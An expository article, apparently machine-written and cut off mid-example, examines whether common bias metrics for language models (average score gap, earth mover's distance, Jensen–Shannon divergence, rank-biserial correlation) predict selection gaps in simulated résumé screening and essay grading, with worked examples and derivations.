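# Checking bias metrics for language models against fairness outcomes

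## What bias metrics claim, and what it means to validate one

A bias metric for a language model is a number that should rise when the model treats groups of people unequally. Researchers compute it from the model's internal representations of words, the text it writes or the scores it gives, and auditors use it to judge whether a system is fit for use. A metric can be popular and easy to compute but still fail to predict the outcome people worry about, so some researchers have begun to check metrics against outcomes. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) does this for large language models (LLMs) that rank job applicants and grade essays. It was published in May 2025 at a workshop on negative results in language processing.

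Suppose an employer has one vacancy and ten applicants. A language model scores each résumé against the job description, and the employer interviews the two applicants with the highest scores. Human resources teams already use language models to screen résumés and match candidates to jobs, according to *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025). Before the employer adopts the system, an auditor runs a batch of test résumés through it and gets a list of each applicant's score and group. The list doesn't show which applicants will compete with each other, or for how many interviews. The auditor must judge from the scores alone whether the system will treat groups, such as women and men, unequally.

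The score itself takes a little construction, because what a language model computes is a probability for each word that could come next. Cyberey and colleagues turn these probabilities into scores with a ranking method by Zhuang and colleagues. The prompt asks whether the candidate is a good fit for the job and demands a bare "Yes" or "No". Software then reads off the probabilities of those two words, rescales them so that they add up to one, and multiplies each by a fixed value, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". In symbols, the score of candidate *a* is

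score(*a*) = Σ P(*y*) · γ(*y*),

where *y* runs over the permitted answers, P is the rescaled probability and γ is the value attached to the answer. If the model puts 0.60 on "Yes", 0.20 on "No" and the remainder on other words, the score is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. For essays graded from 1 to 5 the values are the grades, so a model that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 4 gives the essay 3.5. The detour through probabilities has a practical purpose: a model may answer "Yes" to all ten résumés, and the employer still has to put them in order.

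Turning scores into decisions requires a rule. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes the simplest one, a threshold, under which everyone whose score exceeds a value *t* gets the loan or the interview. The employer above instead uses a quota and takes the *k* highest-ranked candidates. This is typical of allocation tasks, in which a model's output helps decide who gets a limited good. Under a quota, an applicant's result also depends on everybody else's score. If *k* is 2 and the second and third applicants score 0.91 and 0.90, the third misses an interview by one hundredth of a point, while the same difference between the eighth and ninth has no effect on who is interviewed. Cyberey and colleagues study this gap between predictions, which the usual bias metrics summarise, and decisions, which determine who gets the job.

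### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology, adopts a distinction from earlier work between two kinds of harm. Allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources such as credit, or opportunities such as jobs, unfairly between social groups. An applicant who unfairly misses an interview has suffered this kind of harm. Representational harm arises when a system portrays some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. A search engine that returns insulting results for a group's name does representational harm, even though it isn't distributing resources or opportunities.

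Under these definitions, either harm can occur without the other. A model might complete sentences about nurses and engineers along stereotyped lines yet rank their résumés without regard to sex, and the reverse is just as conceivable. Researchers have often assumed that the two harms are linked. Blodgett and colleagues found that 16% of the papers they surveyed named an immediate representational harm, such as stereotyping, alongside a more distant allocational one, usually skewed résumé filtering. Many of these papers used the distant harm to justify studying the immediate one but didn't measure the distant harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a recent review, still describes allocational bias as a direct consequence of representational bias.

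The survey also found that thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, while only four proposed techniques for measuring or mitigating it. Cyberey and colleagues report this as four of the thirty, which is slightly wrong. The survey's appendix lists only two of the four among the thirty, and Blodgett and colleagues classed the motives of the other two as vague or unstated. The mismatch between motivation and technique is therefore, if anything, larger than Cyberey and colleagues report. They add that all four papers studied gender bias in classifying people's occupations, which is a different task from choosing whom to employ. Later measures have not closed this gap. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) reviewed 791 measures of ethical properties of AI and found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a system component to a harm that users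 experienced.

Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harms deserve study in their own right. A stereotype test may therefore measure something that matters even if an employer can't use it to predict who will get interviews.

### Two gaps in who gets selected

To check a metric for use in allocation, one needs a number for the allocation itself. The two in common use come from fairness criteria that Hardt and colleagues set out formally. Demographic parity requires the decision to be independent of group membership:

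Pr(selected | group A) = Pr(selected | group B).

Equal opportunity requires the same equality among qualified people only:

Pr(selected | group A, qualified) = Pr(selected | group B, qualified).

Real selections seldom satisfy either exactly, and the useful quantity is the size of the shortfall. For a quota *k*, let φ(A, *k*) be the proportion of group A's candidates whom the employer selects, and ψ(A, *k*) the proportion of group A's qualified candidates whom the employer selects. The demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap are then

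ΔDP = φ(A, *k*) − φ(B, *k*)

ΔEO = ψ(A, *k*) − ψ(B, *k*).

A positive gap means group A does better, and swapping the two groups reverses the sign. The definition should include the quota because the same ranking can give a different gap when five people get interviews than when two do.

Let the employer now fill twenty vacancies, each with ten applicants and two interviews, so that 40 of 200 applicants get one.

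| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants interviewed | 25 | 15 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 25 |
| Qualified applicants interviewed | 20 | 10 |

The first two rows give ΔDP = 25/100 − 15/100 = 0.10. The last two give ΔEO = 20/50 − 10/25 = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0. Two auditors can therefore both calculate correctly and report different gaps, ten percentage points using ΔDP and zero using ΔEO.

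The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the employer interviews 20 people from each group, and all 20 from A but only 5 from B are qualified, ΔDP drops to zero while ΔEO rises to 0.20. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work by Dwork and colleagues, object to demographic parity partly because it permits this.

The two gaps also require different data. To compute ΔDP, an auditor needs to know who was interviewed and which group each applicant belongs to. ΔEO also requires a label for whether each applicant is qualified. In the lending example of Hardt and colleagues, the label is whether a borrower repays. In hiring, nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so someone has to judge who is qualified.

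### Construct, measure and criterion

Neither gap is unfairness itself. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, urge computer scientists to distinguish what they measure from what they want to know about, using terms from the quantitative social sciences. A construct is an abstraction, such as socioeconomic status or a patient's need for care, that researchers cannot observe and must infer from things they can. A measure is the procedure for inferring it, and always rests on assumptions. Some American health programmes, for instance, choose patients for extra care with models that use future cost as a stand-in for need. Two equally ill patients can have very different costs if one of them has trouble getting to a doctor, so the measure reflects access to care as well as illness.

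Checking a measure against a criterion exposes such a fault. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe how psychologists did this. The investigator gave people a test meant to predict some criterion, obtained an independent measure of the criterion for the same people, and computed the correlation. For the health programmes, the criterion could be patients' actual health, provided the cost model doesn't use it. If groups with equal predicted costs were unequally ill, cost would be a poor measure of need.

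For language models, the construct is unequal treatment, the bias metric is the measure, ΔDP or ΔEO is the criterion (the reference outcome), and the models are the test-takers. Cyberey and colleagues treat a bias score as a prediction of the gap in the decisions that follow. But the criterion is also a measurement, with its own assumptions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed labels to check a measurement against, and that wide use of a label does not make it valid. They add that validity depends on context, so a metric validated for one population and purpose needs to be checked again for another.

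An auditor can check whether a metric is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results when repeated, before asking whether it is right. Jacobs and Wallach focus on test–retest reliability, which requires measurements taken at different times to agree as long as the construct has not changed. In one of their examples, a statistical model of teacher effectiveness gave a respected New York teacher with over 26 years of experience 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A bias metric that changed sign whenever the auditor used a new set of names on the résumés would have the same defect. If the provider updated the model between two audits, however, a change in the metric may be accurate.

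A bias score can be stable without being valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) associates reliability with random error and validity with systematic error. Repeating a measurement averages out only the random error. *BiAxisBias* (2026), which examines how bias scores vary with the wording and format of the test, also separates whether a score is repeatable from how to interpret it.

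Convergent validity is the extent to which a measure correlates with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach add the condition that those other measures must already have been validated. Their example is COMPAS, which estimates whether defendants in American courts will reoffend. It counts arrests as crimes, and its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, which would hide the fault they share. Evaluators of language models can seldom meet this condition. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) observe in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few if any AI benchmarks have established validity, so a new benchmark may appear valid because it agrees with an invalid one. Similarly, two bias metrics that both compare average scores will tend to agree whether or not averages are the right thing to compare.

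Predictive validity is the extent to which a measure predicts an outcome that it ought to predict. The outcome must not already be part of the measure. For example, a height measurement should predict weight to some degree. This is an informative test of the measurement because weight isn't used to measure height.

This condition is hard to meet with a simulated selection. Cyberey and colleagues calculate both the metrics and the selections from the same models' scores, so the two are mathematically related regardless of what real employers do. The check is still worth making, because a summary of the scores can lose the information that determines who ranks in the top two, but it is a weaker test than a comparison with actual hiring. Jacobs and Wallach also describe predictive validity as mainly about a measurement's usefulness rather than its meaning. An auditor with a metric that predicted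 ΔDP perfectly would still not know whether that gap amounts to unfairness.

It remains open because fairness is what Jacobs and Wallach call an essentially contested construct, meaning that it has several theoretical definitions, which depend on context and sometimes conflict. They illustrate this with the dispute over COMPAS. Critics called the tool unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker called it fair because a high-risk rating carried the same probability of reoffending in both groups. When the two groups reoffend at different rates, no such tool can satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the parties were arguing about values, and that the mathematics made the argument harder to follow for the people the tool affected.

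The choice between ΔDP and ΔEO is of the same kind. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) want evaluators to decide three things before they measure: what benefit or harm is at stake, which traits should make no difference to it, and which may justify different treatment. Someone who thinks qualification can justify different treatment will see no unfairness in the employer's twenty vacancies, at least between equally qualified people. Someone who suspects that the labels favour group A, perhaps because they reward schooling that group B could not get, has reason to check ΔDP as well. For those vacancies, a bias metric of zero equals ΔEO, the first person's criterion, but differs from ΔDP, the second person's, by ten percentage points.

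## How a simulated selection produces the reference gaps

The reference gaps in the study by Cyberey and colleagues come from a simulation. A language model scores a set of invented job applicants or real student essays. Software then draws many small pools from that set and selects the top *k* in each, and the researchers compare how often each group was selected. They did this for ten open-weight models released in 2023 and 2024, ranging from TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion.

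### From a job description to a selection

The résumé task uses four real job descriptions, for a software engineer, an HR specialist, a financial analyst and a retail worker, that Bloomberg journalists had already used to audit OpenAI's models. Bloomberg's résumés were mostly rewordings of one profile per job, according to *The Mismeasure of Man and Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024), the first version of the same study, which lists Cyberey as Chen. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 write six new résumés for each job, with a high, medium or low chance of being hired.

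An applicant is one of these résumés with a name at the top. The name signals whether the applicant is a woman or a man, and whether they are white, Black, Asian or Hispanic, which makes eight groups. Each group has 100 names, which the researchers took from Social Security data and American voter files. Six résumés and 100 names allow up to 600 different applicants per group for each job. All groups share the same résumés, so if each group gets the same mix of strong and weak ones, a lasting difference between groups has to come from the names.

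The model reads each applicant separately, and the applicant's score is the rescaled probability of "Yes". *Beyond Yes and No* (Zhuang, Qin and colleagues, 2023) used such scores to rank documents by relevance to a search query. Ranking by the label the model wrote did worse because it left many documents tied. With three labels, ranking quality was 0.40 using the written label and 0.50 using the probabilities, on a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten.

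Zhuang and colleagues found that when a model could only label documents relevant or not relevant, it gave many of the better ones almost the same score, close to 1.0. Adding intermediate labels such as "Somewhat Relevant" separated them. Cyberey and colleagues used "Yes" and "No" for résumés, and the resulting scores are highly left-skewed, with most applicants scoring high and a tail scoring much lower. Very small differences can then decide who gets an interview.

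Each round of the simulation forms a pool by drawing one applicant from each of the eight groups. Software ranks them by score and selects those ranked *k* or better. The pool below is an invented example for the financial analyst job.

| Applicant | Résumé level | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black woman | high | 0.990 | 1 |
| Asian woman | high | 0.985 | 2 |
| Hispanic man | high | 0.983 | 3 |
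| White man | medium | 0.981 | 4 |
| Black man | medium | 0.979 | 5 |
| White woman | high | 0.974 | 6 |
| Asian man | low | 0.962 | 7 |
| Hispanic woman | low | 0.640 | 8 |

If there are two interviews, the Black woman and the Asian woman get them. The Hispanic man misses out by 0.002 and the Hispanic woman by 0.345, but the simulation records both as 0. Every group's selection rate in this one round is either 0 or 1. Comparing rates usefully takes many rounds, after which the software calculates each group's selection rate, φ, and its selection rate among qualified applicants, ψ. Subtracting white men's φ from another group's φ gives that group's ΔDP, and the same subtraction with ψ gives its ΔEO. High-level résumés count as qualified, so the pool above adds one to the denominator of ψ for Hispanic men and nothing for white men.

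Seven groups, four jobs and ten models give 280 values of ΔDP at each quota. These are the values the bias metrics have to predict.

### An example from Llama 2

Chen and colleagues open their paper with the example of Llama 2 7B, a chat model from Meta, which gave Black and Hispanic men higher average scores than white men. But when its rankings were used to fill two places from each pool of eight, white men were selected 7 percentage points more often than Black men and 3 points more often than Hispanic men. An auditor who looked at the average score gap would have concluded that the model favoured Black and Hispanic men.

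In the invented pool, if the Hispanic woman's score fell from 0.640 to 0.200, her group's average would drop but the same candidates would get interviews. A group with a few very low scores can have a poor average and still do well at the top of the list, where candidates are selected. Small score differences near the cutoff hardly move an average but can change who is selected. In the published plot for a single place per pool, average score gaps stay within about 0.05 of zero while selection gaps reach roughly 20 percentage points.

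### How much of a gap is chance

A simulated gap varies from run to run because each run draws different applicants. Cyberey and colleagues report 1,800 rounds for the résumé task and don't give standard errors for the gaps, but these can be estimated from the design.

Take a model that has no preference between the groups, so that everyone in a pool of *n* has the same chance of one of the *k* places. In one round, the difference between a Black man's result and a white man's is +1 if only the Black man gets a place, −1 if only the white man does, and 0 otherwise. The mean is zero, so the variance is the probability that exactly one of the two gets in:

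2*k*(*n* − *k*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

For two places out of eight, this is 24/56, or about 0.43. Treating the two men as independent would give 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, which is too small because they compete for the same places. One man's success makes the other's less likely, so their results differ more often. Using 0.43 instead raises the standard error by about 7%.

Dividing the variance by the number of rounds and taking the square root gives the standard error. With 1,800 rounds, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a model with no preference would show a gap of up to 3 points in either direction in 95% of simulations.

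The paper gives the figure of 1,800 rounds once, for the whole résumé task, so it isn't clear whether the figure applies to each job or to all four together. This matters because each job has its own gap, which would be computed from 450 rounds if the jobs shared the total equally.

| Rounds behind a gap (2 places of 8) | When this applies | Standard error | 95% range with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
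| 450 | one job, if 1,800 is the total | 3.1 points | ±6.0 points |
| 1,800 | one job, if each has 1,800; or all four jobs, if 1,800 is the total | 1.5 points | ±3.0 points |
| 7,200 | all four jobs, if each has 1,800 | 0.8 points | ±1.5 points |

The 7-point gap for Black men in the Llama 2 example lies outside the chance range in every row, although only just at 450 rounds. The 3-point gap for Hispanic men is clearly outside the range at 7,200 rounds, borderline at 1,800 and well inside it at 450. Chen and colleagues present the example as a result for the résumé task without naming a job, so it probably combines all four jobs, in which case the relevant row is 1,800 or 7,200.

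Equal opportunity gaps are noisier because they use only the qualified applicants. If two of the six résumés for each job are at the high level, a group has a qualified applicant in about a third of the rounds, or 600 of 1,800. For selection rates near one half, the 95% range is roughly ±6 points, or about ±11 points if the job has only 450 rounds. Errors this large would also limit how well any metric could correlate with the gaps.

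The error described so far comes from random draws among a fixed set of résumés and names. More rounds would reduce it, but they can't make up for having only six résumés per job, all written by the same language model. Adding a seventh résumé or another 100 names might shift a gap by more than the table suggests.

### What the design choices do to the gap

Changing the quota can create or remove a gap even when the scores stay the same. In the invented pool, neither the Hispanic man nor the white man gets a place at *k* = 2. Only the Hispanic man gets one at *k* = 3, and both do at *k* = 4, so the difference between them goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Cyberey and colleagues describe the task as choosing *k* candidates from a much larger pool, but they test quotas from 1 to 5 with pools of eight. At *k* = 5 most applicants get a place, so the task is closer to rejecting the weakest than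 to picking the best. At *k* = 8 everyone would get a place and every gap would be zero.

The gap between the Hispanic man and the white man also depends on who else is in the invented pool. If the Asian woman withdrew, the Hispanic man would be selected in her place, but the white man still wouldn't be. The pool has exactly one applicant per group, so two Black women never compete with each other, and each group makes up an eighth of the applicants whatever the job. Few employers will have applicants in those proportions.

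The mix of résumés in a pool affects how much the names can change the ranking. Suppose that a name shifts a score by 0.005 at most. If all eight applicants had the same résumé, those shifts would determine the whole ranking. If the pool contained two excellent résumés and six poor ones, the excellent ones would rank at the top almost regardless of the names. The same model could therefore produce a large gap with one set of pools and a small one with another. The paper says that each pool contains a candidate sampled from each group, which suggests that résumé quality varies within pools, but it doesn't describe how the résumés were allotted.

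Every résumé gap compares a group with white men. Subtracting one gap from another gives the difference between two other groups. In the Llama 2 example, the model selected Hispanic men about 4 points more often than Black men. Because all seven gaps for a job share a comparison group, their errors are correlated. If the model happens to select white men unusually often in one run, all seven gaps shift against the other groups. For a model with no preference, the errors of any two gaps have a correlation of one half, so the seven gaps provide less information than seven independent measurements would.

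Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes an audit that used the four-fifths rule from American employment practice. The rule flags a position when a tool recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. The most-recommended group can differ from job to job, and the rule uses a ratio instead of a difference. Suppose the Llama 2 gaps came from selection rates of 28% for white men, 25% for Hispanic men and 21% for Black men, and that no group had a higher rate than white men. The ratios would be 0.89 for Hispanic men and 0.75 for Black men, so the rule would flag only the result for Black men.

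### Ties at the cut

Selecting the top *k* requires a rule for breaking ties at the cutoff, and Cyberey and colleagues don't state one. Choosing at random adds noise but favours nobody. Breaking ties by list order could bias the results. If white men were always listed first, they would win every tie, and the simulation would show a preference that isn't in the model's scores. Exact ties should be less common with probabilities than with written answers, but scores clustered near 1.0 can still be equal after rounding.

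The problem was probably larger in a variant that the published paper leaves out. Chen and colleagues also had models compare candidates two at a time, once in each order. A candidate earned a point for winning in both orders and half a point if the verdict flipped. Llama 2 7B was inconsistent on 56% of résumé pairs and 96% of essay pairs. In a pool of ten essays, an essay whose nine comparisons all flip scores exactly 4.5 points. If flips occurred independently at the 96% rate, about two-thirds of the essays would get that score, and the tie rule would choose many of the winners. The researchers excluded the pairwise essay results from their comparison of models because seven of the ten models were inconsistent on more than half the pairs.

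Other audits do not limit the shortlist to a fixed number of places. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, had 18 models score résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore, with 41 versions of each résumé that differed only in cues such as languages and hobbies. They counted every version with the top score as shortlisted. A model that gave all 41 the same score would therefore show no gap, and no tie-break could create one. But the number of places then depends on the model's scores, so the measure does not simulate competition for a fixed number of interviews. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, used the same measure on 20 base résumés from Australia. Their confidence intervals were very wide, and the order of the ethnic groups changed from model to model.

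Chen and Xiao also tested the effect of forbidding ties. They showed nine models pairs of résumés, one with a section containing cues to ethnic background and one without it. When the models had to choose, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first, and the selection-rate ratio was 0.39 against an Anglo comparator, which would look like severe discrimination. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs and the apparent disparity vanished. A rule for separating equal candidates can therefore produce a large gap by itself. Because the test compared pairs instead of ranking résumés by score, the 0.39 figure does not measure the size of any error in the study by Cyberey and colleagues.

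### The essay task

The essays come from the International Corpus Network of Asian Learners of English (ICNALE), which contains 5,600 essays by 2,600 students from ten Asian countries and territories and by 200 first-language speakers of English. Each writer took a side on whether students should have part-time jobs and whether restaurants should ban smoking. The models graded each essay from 1 to 5 using written criteria for argument, organisation and language. The simulation ran for 1,200 rounds with ten essays in each pool. As with the résumés, it's unclear from the paper whether there were 1,200 rounds for each topic or 1,200 in total.

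The writers fall into eleven groups, ten countries plus the first-language speakers who serve as the comparison group, so a pool of ten can't include every group. Chen and colleagues say they sampled ten candidates at random because the groups differ in size. The corpus has 400 writers each from China, Japan and Thailand but only 100 from Hong Kong. If every writer had the same chance of being drawn, almost half of the pools would contain no first-language speaker. Over 1,200 rounds, about 860 places in the pools would go to first-language speakers and 430 to writers from Hong Kong. With two winners per pool, the 95% range for the gap between these two groups would be close to ±5 points, compared with about ±3 for the gap between first-language speakers and writers from Japan.

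The essay gaps also differ from the résumé gaps because the résumés were identical except for the name, while the essays indicate the writer's group only through the writing. People who grew up speaking English may well write better English essays than people who are learning it. ΔDP therefore can't show whether a selection gap between first-language speakers and Japanese students reflects better essays, a model's tendency to mark down certain phrasing, or both.

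Both tasks end with the model's ranking. Cyberey and colleagues call their selections simulated and acknowledge that final decisions may depend on people and other outside factors. The job applicants in their study were fictional, the students weren't competing for anything, and no employer or school made any of the decisions. In the audit that Stanford HAI describes, by contrast, people had applied for real jobs, and a vendor's software sent its recommendations to the employers.

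## How each metric is related mathematically to the selection gap

Cyberey and colleagues test four metrics against the selection gaps: the average score gap (δ), the earth mover's distance (EMD), the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) and the rank-biserial correlation (RB). Each metric gives a single number for all quotas, whereas a selection gap is specific to one quota. The relationship is easiest to work out for a pool with only two groups, A and B, and no tied scores. Software ranks all *n* applicants together and calculates the selection gap, ΔDP, at every quota from 1 to *n*. Both δ and RB are then weighted sums of these *n* gaps, and EMD is a weighted sum of their absolute values. The metrics disagree because they weight the gaps differently.

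### Adding up the gap over score thresholds

Suppose each group has four applicants.

| Group | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990, 0.988, 0.986, 0.200 | 0.791 |
| B | 0.985, 0.984, 0.983, 0.900 | 0.963 |

The average score gap is the difference between the means:

δ = (1/|A|) Σ score(*a*) − (1/|B|) Σ score(*b*),

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of applicants. Here δ is −0.172, which suggests that the model favours B. But if the employer has two places, both go to A, and ΔDP is 2/4 − 0/4 = +0.5.

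To see how both can be true, imagine that the employer uses a threshold *t* instead of a quota. An applicant with a score of 0.75 gets through at three-quarters of the thresholds between 0 and 1. A group's mean score is therefore its selection rate averaged over all those thresholds, and the difference between two means is the average gap:

δ = ∫₀¹ ΔDP(*t*) d*t*.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011), a paper on evaluating classifiers, uses the same step to show that if someone picks a threshold at random from the score range, their expected loss depends on the scores only through the mean of each class. Essay scores run from 1 to 5, so for essays δ is four times the average gap, a constant factor that doesn't affect correlations.

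EMD is the least average amount by which one group's scores must move to match the other's. For two groups of equal size, an auditor can pair the highest score with the highest, the second with the second and so on. In the example the pairs differ by 0.005, 0.004, 0.003 and 0.700, which gives an EMD of 0.178. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, proved that on a 0–1 scale this equals the average size of the selection gap over evenly spaced thresholds:

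EMD = ∫₀¹ |ΔDP(*t*)| d*t*.

They also proved that EMD equals the expected share of decisions that would change if one group's scores moved the smallest total distance needed to match the other's. With a random threshold, moving A's scores to match B's in this way would change 17.8% of the decisions about A's applicants on average.

Jiang and colleagues wanted a stricter criterion than equal means or equal selection rates at one threshold, because neither rules out a gap elsewhere on the scale. An EMD of zero rules out such gaps because it requires identical score distributions. EMD is always at least |δ|, and the two are equal if the same group leads or ties at every threshold. When that holds for every comparison, EMD and |δ| rank models the same way.

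A threshold rule and a quota are closely connected. In the example, any threshold from 0.986 up to just below 0.988 selects two people. The gap stays constant between neighbouring scores, so the integral for δ becomes a sum over quotas:

δ = Σ (*s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₊₁) · ΔDP(*k*),

where *s*ₖ is the *k*th-highest score in the pool and the score after the last is taken as 0. The gap at each quota has a weight equal to the difference in score between the last person selected and the first person rejected. EMD uses the same weights but replaces each gap with its absolute value.

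### Adding up the gap over quotas

RB depends only on the order of the applicants. It compares every member of A with every member of B:

RB = *f* − *u*,

where *f* is the share of these pairs in which A's member ranks higher and *u* is the share in which B's member does. In the example, each of A's top three applicants outranks all four of B's, while A's last applicant outranks none of them. A wins 12 of the 16 pairs, so RB is 12/16 − 4/16 = +0.5.

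The number of pairs that A wins is the Mann–Whitney statistic *U*, which statisticians use to test whether one group tends to score higher than another. It can be calculated from ranks without going through the pairs. Numbered from the bottom of the list, A's applicants have ranks 1, 6, 7 and 8, which add up to 22. The smallest possible total for four applicants is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and *U* is the excess, 12. Chen and colleagues show that RB is this statistic on a different scale:

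RB = 2*U* / (|A| · |B|) − 1.

An auditor can therefore use the significance test for *U*. The derivation assumes that no pairs are tied, so any tied pair must add one half to *U*.

The ranks also connect RB to the selection gaps. The applicant at the top of a list of eight gets a place at all eight quotas, the next at seven of them, and the last only when everyone does. The number of quotas at which an applicant succeeds is thus the applicant's rank counted from the bottom. Adding up a group's selection rate over all quotas gives its mean rank, 22/4 = 5.5 for A and 14/4 = 3.5 for B, and the gaps add up to the difference, 2. In terms of *U*, the two mean ranks are

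A: *U*/|A| + (|A| + 1)/2

B: (|A| · |B| − *U*)/|B| + (|B| + 1)/2.

Subtracting the second from the first and simplifying gives *n*/2 times RB. Therefore

RB = (2/*n*) Σ ΔDP(*k*),

with the sum running from *k* = 1 to *n*. RB is twice the average gap over all quotas, whatever the sizes of the two groups. The factor of two is there because no ranking can keep the gap at its maximum throughout. If all of A ranks above all of B, the gap climbs steadily to 1 as A's members take the first places, then falls back to 0 as B's members take the rest. Its average is one half, and RB is 1.

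*Threshold Choice Methods* contains the equivalent result for classifiers. If someone randomly chooses what proportion to select, instead of randomly choosing a threshold, the expected difference between the selection rates of the two classes depends only on how often a member of one class outranks a member of the other. With groups in place of classes, choosing a score threshold at random gives δ, and choosing a proportion at random gives RB.

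### Why bunched scores defeat δ and EMD

Setting out the example quota by quota shows where the opposite signs come from.

| Quota | Last place goes to | ΔDP | Weight in δ and EMD | Weight in RB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +0.25 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| 2 | A | +0.50 | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| 3 | A | +0.75 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 4 | B | +0.50 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 5 | B | +0.25 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 6 | B | 0 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
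| 7 | B | −0.25 | 0.700 | 0.25 |
| 8 | A | 0 | 0.200 | 0.25 |

A leads at every quota from 1 to 5, but those five quotas have a total weight of only 0.007 and add 0.003 to δ. B leads only when seven of the eight applicants get a place, but that quota has a weight of 0.700 and contributes −0.175. EMD has the same problem because 0.175 of its 0.178 comes from the quota of seven, which matters little to an employer with two vacancies.

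If A's lowest score rises from 0.200 to 0.890, that applicant is still last and the same people get places at every quota, so the selection gaps and RB don't change. But δ moves from −0.172 to +0.0005, and EMD falls from 0.178 to 0.0055.

RB is δ computed from ranks instead of scores, divided by *n*/2, so the two would have been proportional if the eight scores had been evenly spaced. The résumé scores in the study by Cyberey and colleagues are left-skewed. Crowding at the top shrinks the weights for small quotas, which are usually the ones that matter in hiring, and the tail of low scores enlarges the weights for large quotas. In an extreme case, everyone in A scores about 0.990 and everyone in B about 0.985. EMD is then about 0.005, yet an employer with exactly as many places as A has applicants would select everyone in A and nobody in B.

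### Differences without direction or order

JSD can't be written as a sum of selection gaps. To calculate it from a sample, an auditor typically sorts the scores into bins and finds the share of each group in each bin. If *P* and *Q* are the shares for the two groups and *M* is the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

with the sums running over the bins and empty bins adding nothing. JSD is 0 when the shares match in every bin and 1 when the groups have no bin in common. The choice of bins can matter a great deal. For the eight scores above, JSD is about 0.14 with bins 0.1 wide and 1 with bins 0.001 wide.

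JSD and EMD stay the same when A and B are exchanged, so neither shows which group scores higher. Cyberey and colleagues allow for this by comparing both metrics with the absolute size of the gap. This only partly solves the problem for JSD, because its formula also ignores where the bins lie on the scale. Suppose each group has four applicants and there are four places. If two of A's applicants score 0.9 and two score 0.1, while all of B's score around 0.5, each group gets two places and the gap is 0. If two of A's applicants instead score 0.5 and two score 0.1, while all of B's score around 0.9, B gets all four places and the size of the gap is 1. JSD is 1 in both cases because the groups share no bins.

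By Pinsker's inequality, the selection gap at a threshold on the boundary between two bins can't exceed about 1.18 times the square root of JSD. A JSD of 0.01 therefore limits the gap at these thresholds to 12 percentage points. The limit doesn't apply to a threshold inside a bin. In the example, with bins 0.1 wide, seven of the eight applicants share the top bin, so the threshold for selecting the best two falls inside it.

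### Bringing in qualification

RB contains no information about who is qualified. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, propose a related measure, xAUC, that does. The name comes from the area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of ranking accuracy, which equals the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. In hiring terms, xAUC(A, B) is the probability that a random qualified member of A ranks above a random unqualified member of B. The measure of unfairness is the difference when the groups change places:

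ΔxAUC = xAUC(A, B) − xAUC(B, A).

Without ties, the share *f* in the formula for RB is also an AUC, but with group membership as the outcome. It combines four comparisons: qualified A with unqualified B, unqualified A with qualified B, and the two in which both applicants have the same status. RB can therefore be positive just because a larger share of A's applicants are qualified. For the earlier employer with twenty vacancies, half of A's applicants were qualified and a quarter of B's. If a model ranks every qualified applicant above every unqualified one and otherwise orders them at random, ΔxAUC is 0 because the model makes no ranking errors, but RB is 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25.

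The two measures suit different reference gaps. ΔDP also responds to differences in qualification, so it is natural to compare it with RB. For ΔEO, Cyberey and colleagues calculate each metric on qualified candidates only. ΔxAUC matches neither measure exactly, because it concerns whether qualified people in one group rank below unqualified people in the other. Kallus and Zhou illustrate this with a model they trained on the COMPAS data about defendants. The model's AUC was similar within each race, at 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants. The probability that it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend as safer than a white defendant who reoffended violently was 0.60. With the races exchanged, the probability was 0.81.

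RB among qualified people is twice the "average equality gap", which *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) had introduced earlier to check software that detects toxic comments. The gap compares the scores of comments that mention a particular identity with the scores of the remaining comments that have the same true label. A gap of zero means that the two groups have equal mean ranks. Their mean scores can still differ, for example because of one very low score, so Borkan and colleagues' statement that the two score distributions then have identical means isn't true in general.

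### When RB is zero and the selection is unequal

Equal weights protect RB from bunched scores, but they create a different problem. Suppose the eight applicants rank in the order

A A B B B B A A.

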